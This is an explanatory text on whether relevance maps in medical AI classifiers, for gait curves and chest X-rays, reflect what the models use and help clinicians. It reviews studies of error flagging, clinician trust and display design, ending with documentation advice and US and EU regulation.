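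A model's performance can also improve without its maps matching the expected regions any better. Viviano and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in data where the direction of the X-ray beam was correlated with the diagnosis, then reversed that correlation in the test data. Training a network to respond similarly to full and scrambled images raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but its maps did not overlap more with the radiologists' boxes. A gradient-based penalty produced the best overlap on one measure, but its AUC was only 0.49, no better than chance.

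### Building a detector for each sign

The most intrusive option is to replace the single classifier with several smaller ones. For true equinus, one would detect whether the foot points down in stance, another would detect whether the knee is straight, and a simple rule would combine their outputs. Clinicians could see each finding, and would see conflicting findings for a discordant patient.

Each detector should receive only its own region. If the ankle detector also receives the knee curve, it may use that curve to predict the ankle sign, because the knee and ankle signs usually occur together. Separate outputs alone do not prevent this. Faruqui and Dubey's network had one output for each abnormality, but most of the relevance lay outside the boxes before they added the penalty.

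In gait analysis, software can calculate many signs directly from the joint angles, but in imaging, experts would have to label every sign in the training data. The design also limits the model to signs that clinicians already know, so a network built this way could not have revealed the tumour-adipose feature in colon cancer.

### Results at other hospitals

In theory, a model that uses medically sensible regions should work better at a new hospital. Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GazeRIB* with eye-tracking recordings from five radiologists and three trainees, who had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. They darkened the parts of each image that the reader had not looked at and trained seven kinds of network on the darkened images. They then retrained only the final layers on the full images.

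The networks graded the severity of lung disease on 2,897 X-rays from Emory Healthcare in the United States. Without further training, they also separated normal from abnormal X-rays in two outside collections, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA and MIMIC-Eye. The table shows the average change in AUC, in percentage points, compared with networks trained without gaze.

| Gaze used in training | Emory | SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | MIMIC-Eye |
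|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average of eight) | +1.60 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three trainees | +4.70 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | +4.33 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| Four radiologists and one trainee | +4.12 | +2.39 | −0.58 |
| All eight readers | +5.90 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

Training on the gaze of any group of readers improved the results on the first outside collection, but made no statistically significant difference on the second. Training on a single reader's gaze made the results on the second collection significantly worse on average. The radiologist whose gaze produced the largest gain in F1 score at Emory came last of the eight on both outside collections, so a hospital cannot safely choose a reader based on its own results.

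It is also unclear how much of the gain came from gaze. The researchers trained only the final layers of the comparison networks, but they first retrained every layer of the gaze networks. To separate the effect of gaze from that of the extra retraining, they would need to retrain every layer on the same 80 images without masks, or with masks taken from other images.

Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, combined radiologists' annotations with a loss term that made the maps for different diseases less alike. The AUC rose from 88.1 to 89.3 per cent. The loss term alone also gave 89.3, and the annotations alone gave 88.4, so the annotations seem to have added little to the AUC. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the gain may not carry over to another hospital.

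### Accepting or rejecting the retrained model

Before retraining, the team should write down what has to improve and how much loss it will tolerate elsewhere. It can then test the new model in this order:

1. **Train a fair control.** The control has the same data, network and amount of training, but not the remedy. The team trains both versions from several random starting points.
2. **Repeat the removal tests.** Developers replace the ankle, the knee and both together, and also retrain without the ankle. If the aim was to make the model use the ankle, changing the ankle should now affect the output.
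3. **Repeat the discordant-patient test.** This needs patients whom the team did not use in training or in choosing the remedy.
4. **Check everyone else.** The team compares sensitivity and false alarms with the old model's results in every group, since a gain in one can hide a loss in another.
5. **Test the promised advantage.** If the reason for retraining was robustness, the new model has to do better with noise, missing signals or data from another site.

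The fourth step matters because a smaller gap between groups is not always an improvement. Suppose retraining changes the earlier invented results for true equinus as follows:

| Legs with true equinus | Old model recognised | New model recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs (180) | 171 (95%) | 160 (89%) |
| Ankle sign only (20) | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |
| All (200) | 179 (89.5%) | 176 (88%) |

The gap has shrunk from 55 points to nine, but the new model misses three more legs in total. A hospital might still prefer the new model if missing a discordant patient does more harm than missing other patients, or if discordant patients are more common in its clinic than in the test.

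The relevance map should not count towards accepting the retrained model. If the map now highlights the ankle but replacing the ankle curve still doesn't change the output, the retraining has failed. The new map would also be more dangerous than the old one, because clinicians would believe that the model uses the ankle curve when it does not.

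## Showing and interpreting the mismatch in clinical decision support

Clinicians usually notice a mismatch while reading one patient's result and want to know whether it makes that result less trustworthy. It does only if mismatches are more common when the model is wrong. Suppose a model misclassifies 10 per cent of legs, and half of its relevance maps leave out an expected region, both when the model is right and when it is wrong. A clinician who notices this mismatch should still put the chance of an error at 10 per cent. If the mismatch appeared in 75 per cent of the wrong results and 50 per cent of the correct ones, the chance would rise to only about 14 per cent.

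Many mismatches also affect a whole class. In the gaitXplorer study, the experts distrusted the maps of all five legs with true equinus, although the sample contained no misclassified cases. If a model does not use the ankle in any leg with true equinus, a pale ankle curve cannot help a clinician identify the legs that the model misclassifies.

The shape of the patient's curves is more informative than the colours the map gives them. In the earlier invented test, the model missed most legs with true equinus that showed the ankle sign without the knee sign. If the foot points down but the knee is not straight, clinicians therefore have reason to doubt that model's answer, whatever the map highlights.

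### Maps and errors at three sites

The largest direct test of saliency maps as error warnings dates from November 2026. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both models on X-rays of other patients from the same hospital, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi that they treated as one site. Each model made 303,768 decisions, covering up to 12 findings on each of 25,554 X-rays.

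The researchers focused on flags, decisions where the model reported a finding. Between 47 and 66 per cent of flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so a reliable warning would have been valuable.

The researchers first checked whether the highest point of each Grad-CAM map fell on the abnormality. For 520 findings at Stanford, radiologists had outlined the abnormality, and other radiologists had marked its most representative point. That point fell inside the outline in 88.8 per cent of cases. The highest point of the map did so in 57.5 per cent for the convolutional network and 38.1 per cent for the transformer.

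The maps often peaked in the wrong place even when the classifier was right. Among all the outlined findings at Stanford that the convolutional network correctly flagged, 31 per cent of the maps peaked outside the outline. For the transformer, the figure was 85 per cent. Grad-CAM probably suited the transformer badly, since its maps agreed poorly with those of two other explanation methods, but a radiologist looking at the screen could not know that.

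To test the maps as warnings, the researchers measured how concentrated the relevance in each map was in the chest, dividing the share of relevance inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80 per cent of the relevance, the score is 1.6. Evenly spread relevance gives a score of 1. They compared this score with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for reporting a finding. The table gives the AUC for separating correct flags from wrong ones.

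| Model and score | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, map concentration | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Convolutional network, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Convolutional network, change from adding the map | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, map concentration | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Transformer, change from adding the map | 0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

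The baseline for the "adding the map" rows is a detector that combined confidence with a check on whether the model gave a similar output for the mirror image. The researchers fitted this detector at the NIH and used it unchanged elsewhere. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding the maps at any site.

Confidence was a modest but usable signal of whether a flag was wrong. When the researchers kept only the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags in Hanoi, the share of wrong flags fell from 56.6 to 42.1 per cent. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it only to 50.3 per cent. At the NIH, selecting flags by their maps was slightly worse than keeping them all.

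The score is a crude measure of plausibility because it records only whether relevance falls on the chest, not whether it falls on the right part. The convolutional network nearly always passed that test, with median scores of 1.55 to 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags. Comparing the relevance with a list of expected regions for each finding might detect more errors, but the study did not include this comparison.

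### Why the relation reversed between hospitals

At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong than other flags with similar confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as evidence of error. In Hanoi, the convolutional network's flags were more often right when their maps were concentrated, so the same rule made the detector worse.

A change in the mix of findings can produce such a reversal even if the maps contain no information about individual errors. In the following invented example, flags for an enlarged heart always have concentrated maps, and flags for pleural thickening always have diffuse ones. Within each finding, the maps of correct and wrong flags look identical.

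| Hospital | Enlarged heart: correct flags | Pleural thickening: correct flags | AUC of map concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40 |
| B | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.75 |

A concentrated map shows only which finding the model reported, even though it seems to be a warning at hospital A and a reassurance at hospital B.

The real data looked much like this. When Chapagai and colleagues analysed each finding separately for the convolutional network, the median AUC was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. They concluded that the mix of cases probably explains much of the reversal, but could not establish the cause. The labels also differed. Software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the flags counted as wrong there may have been real findings. All the Hanoi X-rays were taken from back to front, while almost two in five of the NIH test images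 were taken from front to back. Two other explanation methods showed the same shift for the convolutional network, so a quirk of Grad-CAM is unlikely to have caused it.

The researchers also refitted the detector with labelled cases from each site. This corrected the direction of the rule in Hanoi but did not improve the detection of wrong flags. It somewhat improved the detection of missed findings at the two outside sites, where the AUC rose by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of model and site. A hospital would need local labelled cases to get that benefit, and the researchers recommend using such cases to set the thresholds instead. With the NIH thresholds, the convolutional network detected 42.4 per cent of oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases at the NIH and 0.8 per cent at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford patients fairly well.

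### How clinicians react when the reasons differ from theirs

None of these results involved a clinician looking at the maps. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics as they used AICare, which predicts risk from patients' records. AICare shows the patient's risk over time, lists the most influential factors and lets the user click through to the underlying values. A language model adds a written recommendation.

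Some disagreements made the clinicians think again, while others ended their trust in the system. One kidney specialist, who usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, said that the system's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone had "opened up my thinking" and would prompt her to check the literature. A chief physician distrusted the system when it prioritized cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, where this contradicted conventional knowledge. Another objected that the written recommendation mentioned digestive disease when the recorded value was zero. Zhu and colleagues concluded that clinicians learn from a disagreement only when they find the system's reasons clinically plausible.

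This shows how clinicians react, but not whether they react correctly. Nobody tested whether the model gave sodium the right weight or cystatin C the wrong one. With AICare, the clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. Accuracy, measured for only eight of them, rose from 62.5 to 72.5 per cent. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the clinicians may have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

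Experience may also affect how clinicians use the system. In screen recordings, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as junior ones. Zhu and colleagues think the senior clinicians were testing the system's logic, while the juniors were using the system to organise their own thinking, but only three juniors contributed recordings.

Radiologists reacted more harshly to static heatmaps in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025). The model identified muscle affected by distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases, on MRI scans with 94.8 per cent accuracy. Seven radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers, looked at five of its heatmaps. They complained that the maps highlighted areas outside the relevant muscles and covered some muscles only in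 part. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

The radiologists were probably right to distrust the maps. On average, blurring the most highlighted parts of the images first changed the model's output barely more than blurring the least highlighted parts first. The maps were therefore poor evidence of what the model used, and they seem to have damaged the reputation of an accurate model. A team can avoid this by testing its maps for faithfulness before showing them to anyone.

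The radiologists also disagreed about what the maps should have shown. For one image, the share of relevance inside the expected area ranged from 0 to 83 per cent, depending on which radiologist had drawn the area. A mismatch on screen may therefore reflect disagreement among radiologists about the expected area.

### False confirmation

A map can also cause false confirmation, which occurs when highlighting a region the clinician expects makes a wrong answer more convincing. For example, a model might wrongly report pneumonia and highlight a part of the lung where pneumonia often appears. A doctor who checks only whether the location makes sense would accept the error.

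*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) is a randomised study of whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. In it, 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases. They were right 73.0 per cent of the time without help. Suggestions from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the same suggestions with explanations lowered it by 9.1 points. Chance could explain this small difference, so the study gives no good evidence that the explanations helped clinicians resist the bias.

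The wider literature shows a similar gap between what clinicians think of explanations and what explanations do for them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of which used relevance maps or similar methods. The table includes only studies that measured the outcome explicitly.

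| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect | Mixed | No effect | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to wrong suggestions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The count for diagnostic decisions is probably too favourable to explanations. Some studies compared giving clinicians both a suggestion and a map with giving them no help, so the map's effect cannot be separated from the suggestion's. One study measured the two effects separately, with the 35 neurosurgeons whose plausibility ratings Jin and colleagues reanalysed. According to the review, they graded brain tumours correctly 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the model's suggestion and 88.5 per cent after they also saw a relevance map. Only the first increase was statistically significant. Of the decisions the surgeons changed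 because of the map, 31 per cent changed for the worse.

Other studies in the review had similar results. In one, ten clinicians followed 86 per cent of a model's suggestions, even though the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases. In a breast cancer diagnosis study with 28 clinicians, accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. In the review's only low-risk study of real-time use, 45 emergency physicians saw Grad-CAM maps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses. The review covers only imaging, so it has no evidence on gait curves.

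*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate experiment that isolated the effect of relevance displays by giving every participant the model's suggestion. Thirty-one medical geneticists tried to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, first alone and then with help. Eighteen saw only the model's suggestion, and 13 also saw two kinds of relevance display. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points in both groups. Confidence fell by 0.15 in the group with the displays and by 0.06 in the other group, on a scale from −2 to 2. The displays may have made participants more doubtful, but the groups were too small to establish a difference.

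Ud Din and colleagues appear to count the same experiment as favourable to relevance maps, since they describe a facial tool that 31 geneticists rated highly. Sümer and colleagues themselves reported that the geneticists liked the predicted probabilities but on average rated the maps as unhelpful. The review's tallies are therefore best read as a rough guide.

One photograph in the experiment shows how a map can mislead even when it highlights a real sign. The child had Kabuki syndrome, but the model gave an 89.5 per cent probability to a different condition, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. The map highlighted the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic shape in Kabuki syndrome. An expert on the research team thought many clinicians might not know this sign, and that the highlight may have distracted them or made them doubt the correct diagnosis. This is a single case, but a display showing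 which diagnosis each region supported might have been clearer.

### A display for true equinus

These results support showing clinicians facts they can check rather than a coloured curve to approve. The example below uses invented figures for one leg that an imaginary model has classified as true equinus. It puts the regions clinicians expect beside those the model used, then adds what the patient's own curves show.

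| Side-view region | What clinicians expect | Effect on the model's answer | This leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle during stance | Required: the foot points down | Very small | The foot points down |
| Knee during stance | Required: the knee is straight | Large | The knee is straight |
| Hip in late stance | Supporting: the hip extends fully | Moderate | The hip extends slightly less than usual |

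The third column should come from occlusion tests on this leg, not from the relevance colours. The last column matters most to the patient. Here the ankle and knee findings are consistent, so the fact that the model does not use the ankle is no particular reason to doubt its answer.

The rest of the display needs only a few lines of text.

| Element | Wording on the screen | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
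| Classes compared | "True equinus 76%, jump gait 16%, apparent equinus 4%, crouch gait 4%. The model cannot suggest any other pattern." | A region may be typical of true equinus and still do little to separate it from jump gait. |
| Removal test | "A model retrained without the ankle curve was about as accurate. The current model missed 12 of 20 test legs that had the ankle sign without the knee sign." | The average result sounds reassuring, so the display must also give the result for discordant patients. |
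| Confidence | "At this hospital, the model was right for about three in four legs with similar confidence." | A percentage means little until someone has compared it with local results. |
| Reading note | "A region without colour may still be abnormal. Colour shows what affected the choice among these four patterns." | Clinicians who are used to group-difference maps may read an unmarked curve as normal. |

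For the network in the published cerebral palsy study, the removal line would have to read "not tested".

If this leg's knee were not straight, the display should show a warning above everything else: "The ankle and knee signs disagree. This model is often wrong for such legs." The warning has to depend on the signs, not the suggested class. When the model misses true equinus, it gives the leg another label, so a warning attached only to "true equinus" would not appear for that leg.

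The software could also have clinicians enter their own classification before it reveals the model's, which is how the senior gaitXplorer expert chose to work. It could then show the suggestion, the confidence and any warning, with the table of regions one click away. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing details in layers like this, after several AICare users complained of cluttered charts.

### Which parts clinicians have tried

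Clinicians have tried several of these elements separately, but no published study appears to have tested the whole display, or any display of a known mismatch.

Showing the model's confidence has the most support. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 47 neurosurgeons saw mock-ups of a system that outlines structures during pituitary surgery. The surgeons rated five kinds of additional information from 1 to 5. A map of the model's certainty averaged 4.18, and a percentage for each structure averaged 4.08. A relevance map came last at 3.62, and the surgeons did not rank it significantly above having no explanation. One surgeon commented that the map showed where the model was looking but not whether it was confident.

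The survey measured preferences for a single still image, so it cannot show that certainty displays lead to better decisions. Some surgeons asked what they should do with a figure such as 75 per cent when working next to a major artery. Surgeons therefore need some guidance on how to act on a percentage.

A small study in Denmark supports showing the competing classes. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five psychologists who screen patients for online therapy. Their model chooses among treatments for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. The user can select any of the four and see the evidence for and against it side by side, and a separate plot shows how uncertain each probability is. The psychologists said this resembled their own reasoning and helped them trust the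 model, but only for low-risk tasks such as screening before an interview. The study did not measure whether they made better decisions.

Some evidence suggests that weighing both sides helps clinicians avoid errors. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, only two studies showed a clear improvement in clinicians' resistance to wrong suggestions, and both had clinicians compare alternatives. Both studies were small. One gave ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent.

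| Element | Evidence from clinicians | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance colours | Many studies, with no reliable gain over the suggestion alone | Whether gait specialists would react differently |
| Confidence | 47 surgeons preferred it | Whether it improves decisions about gait |
| Competing classes, with evidence for and against | Five psychologists found it helpful; a similar method helped ten clinicians avoid errors | Whether it works for regions of a curve |
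| Details on request | AICare users complained of clutter | Whether layering helps, since nobody compared the two designs |
| Expected and used regions side by side | None | Everything |
| Removal test and warning about discordant signs | None | Everything |
| Note about unmarked regions | None | Everything |

A hospital could test the untried elements in a small experiment. Gait specialists would classify the same legs with the suggestion alone, with the suggestion and a relevance map, and with the full display, several weeks apart and in varying order. The sample would need enough wrong suggestions and discordant legs to analyse separately. Sümer and colleagues made sure that the model was wrong about a third of their photographs. The main results would be how often specialists accept a wrong suggestion and how often they reject a correct one, with ratings of trust as a secondary result.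 A display that only made specialists more suspicious would lower the first rate but raise the second.

### What belongs in the user documentation

A mismatch that affects a whole class is a property of the model, so the full account belongs in the documentation and in staff training. The screen needs only the short version and whatever concerns the patient. The documentation should cover:

- **The task:** the classes, the patients and equipment in the training data, and how the training cases got their labels.
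- **The expectations:** the list of expected regions, who drew it up, the choice of classes they had in mind and how far they agreed.
- **The map:** the method, its resolution, the class it explains, the cut-offs between colours and the results of the faithfulness tests.
- **The mismatch:** each expected region that the model neglects and each unexpected region that it uses, with the removal tests, the results for discordant patients and their confidence intervals. "Too few patients to tell" is a legitimate entry.
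- **Local performance:** the thresholds in use, and how often the model was right at each level of confidence at this hospital.
- **The version:** what changed after any retraining, since the same accuracy can hide a different set of used regions.

The documentation should also state that a plausible map does not confirm an answer.

### What should trigger a review

A clinician should review a result without relying on the model when the patient's signs conflict, when the leading classes have similar probabilities, or when the recording has a fault such as a misplaced marker. In the invented test, 20 of the 200 legs with true equinus had conflicting signs, and these included 12 of the 21 legs the model missed. Reviewing those 20 would have given the hospital a chance to correct more than half of the errors. A rule that required review whenever the model made little use of the ankle would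 have selected nearly all 200 legs, and staff would soon have ignored it.

An unusual relevance map is a weaker reason to question a single result. A team can collect such maps for a regular audit, but the chest X-ray study offers little support for using them to flag individual results.

Other events call for a review of the model itself:

- The hospital starts using the model at a new site, or changes its cameras, markers or recording protocol.
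- Developers retrain the model, or add or remove a class.
- Clinicians override its suggestions more often than before, or more often for one class.
- Discordant patients become more common than they were in the test.
- The typical relevance map for a class changes.

A change in the typical map shows only that something is different. Chapagai and colleagues found that when a model moved to a new hospital, relevance within individual findings often became more or less concentrated, but the direction depended on the finding and the type of network. At Hanoi, for example, the convolutional network's maps became less concentrated for four of the ten findings compared, while the network ranked patients better overall than at the NIH. The team would need to check a sample of local cases before deciding whether the model had become less reliable.

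### US and EU rules in December 2026

US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, and the software must not analyse medical images, or patterns or signals from a signal acquisition system. A chest X-ray classifier is therefore a device however well its outputs are explained, and a classifier of motion-capture curves almost certainly is too. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this software in January 2026, but guidance cannot remove the condition about images and signals because it is in the statute.

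The guidance is still a useful model for documentation. It recommends explaining in plain language the software's purpose and inputs, how its developers built and validated the algorithm, and any missing or unexpected data for the patient.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. A gait classifier that informs treatment would normally fall into this group. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 13 requires instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known risks and help users interpret its output, but neither article requires a relevance map.

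These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay to as late as August 2028. The clinician studies offer manufacturers preparing for Article 14 little support for using a heatmap to prevent over-reliance. An experiment measuring how often clinicians accept the model's wrong suggestions would provide much more direct evidence.
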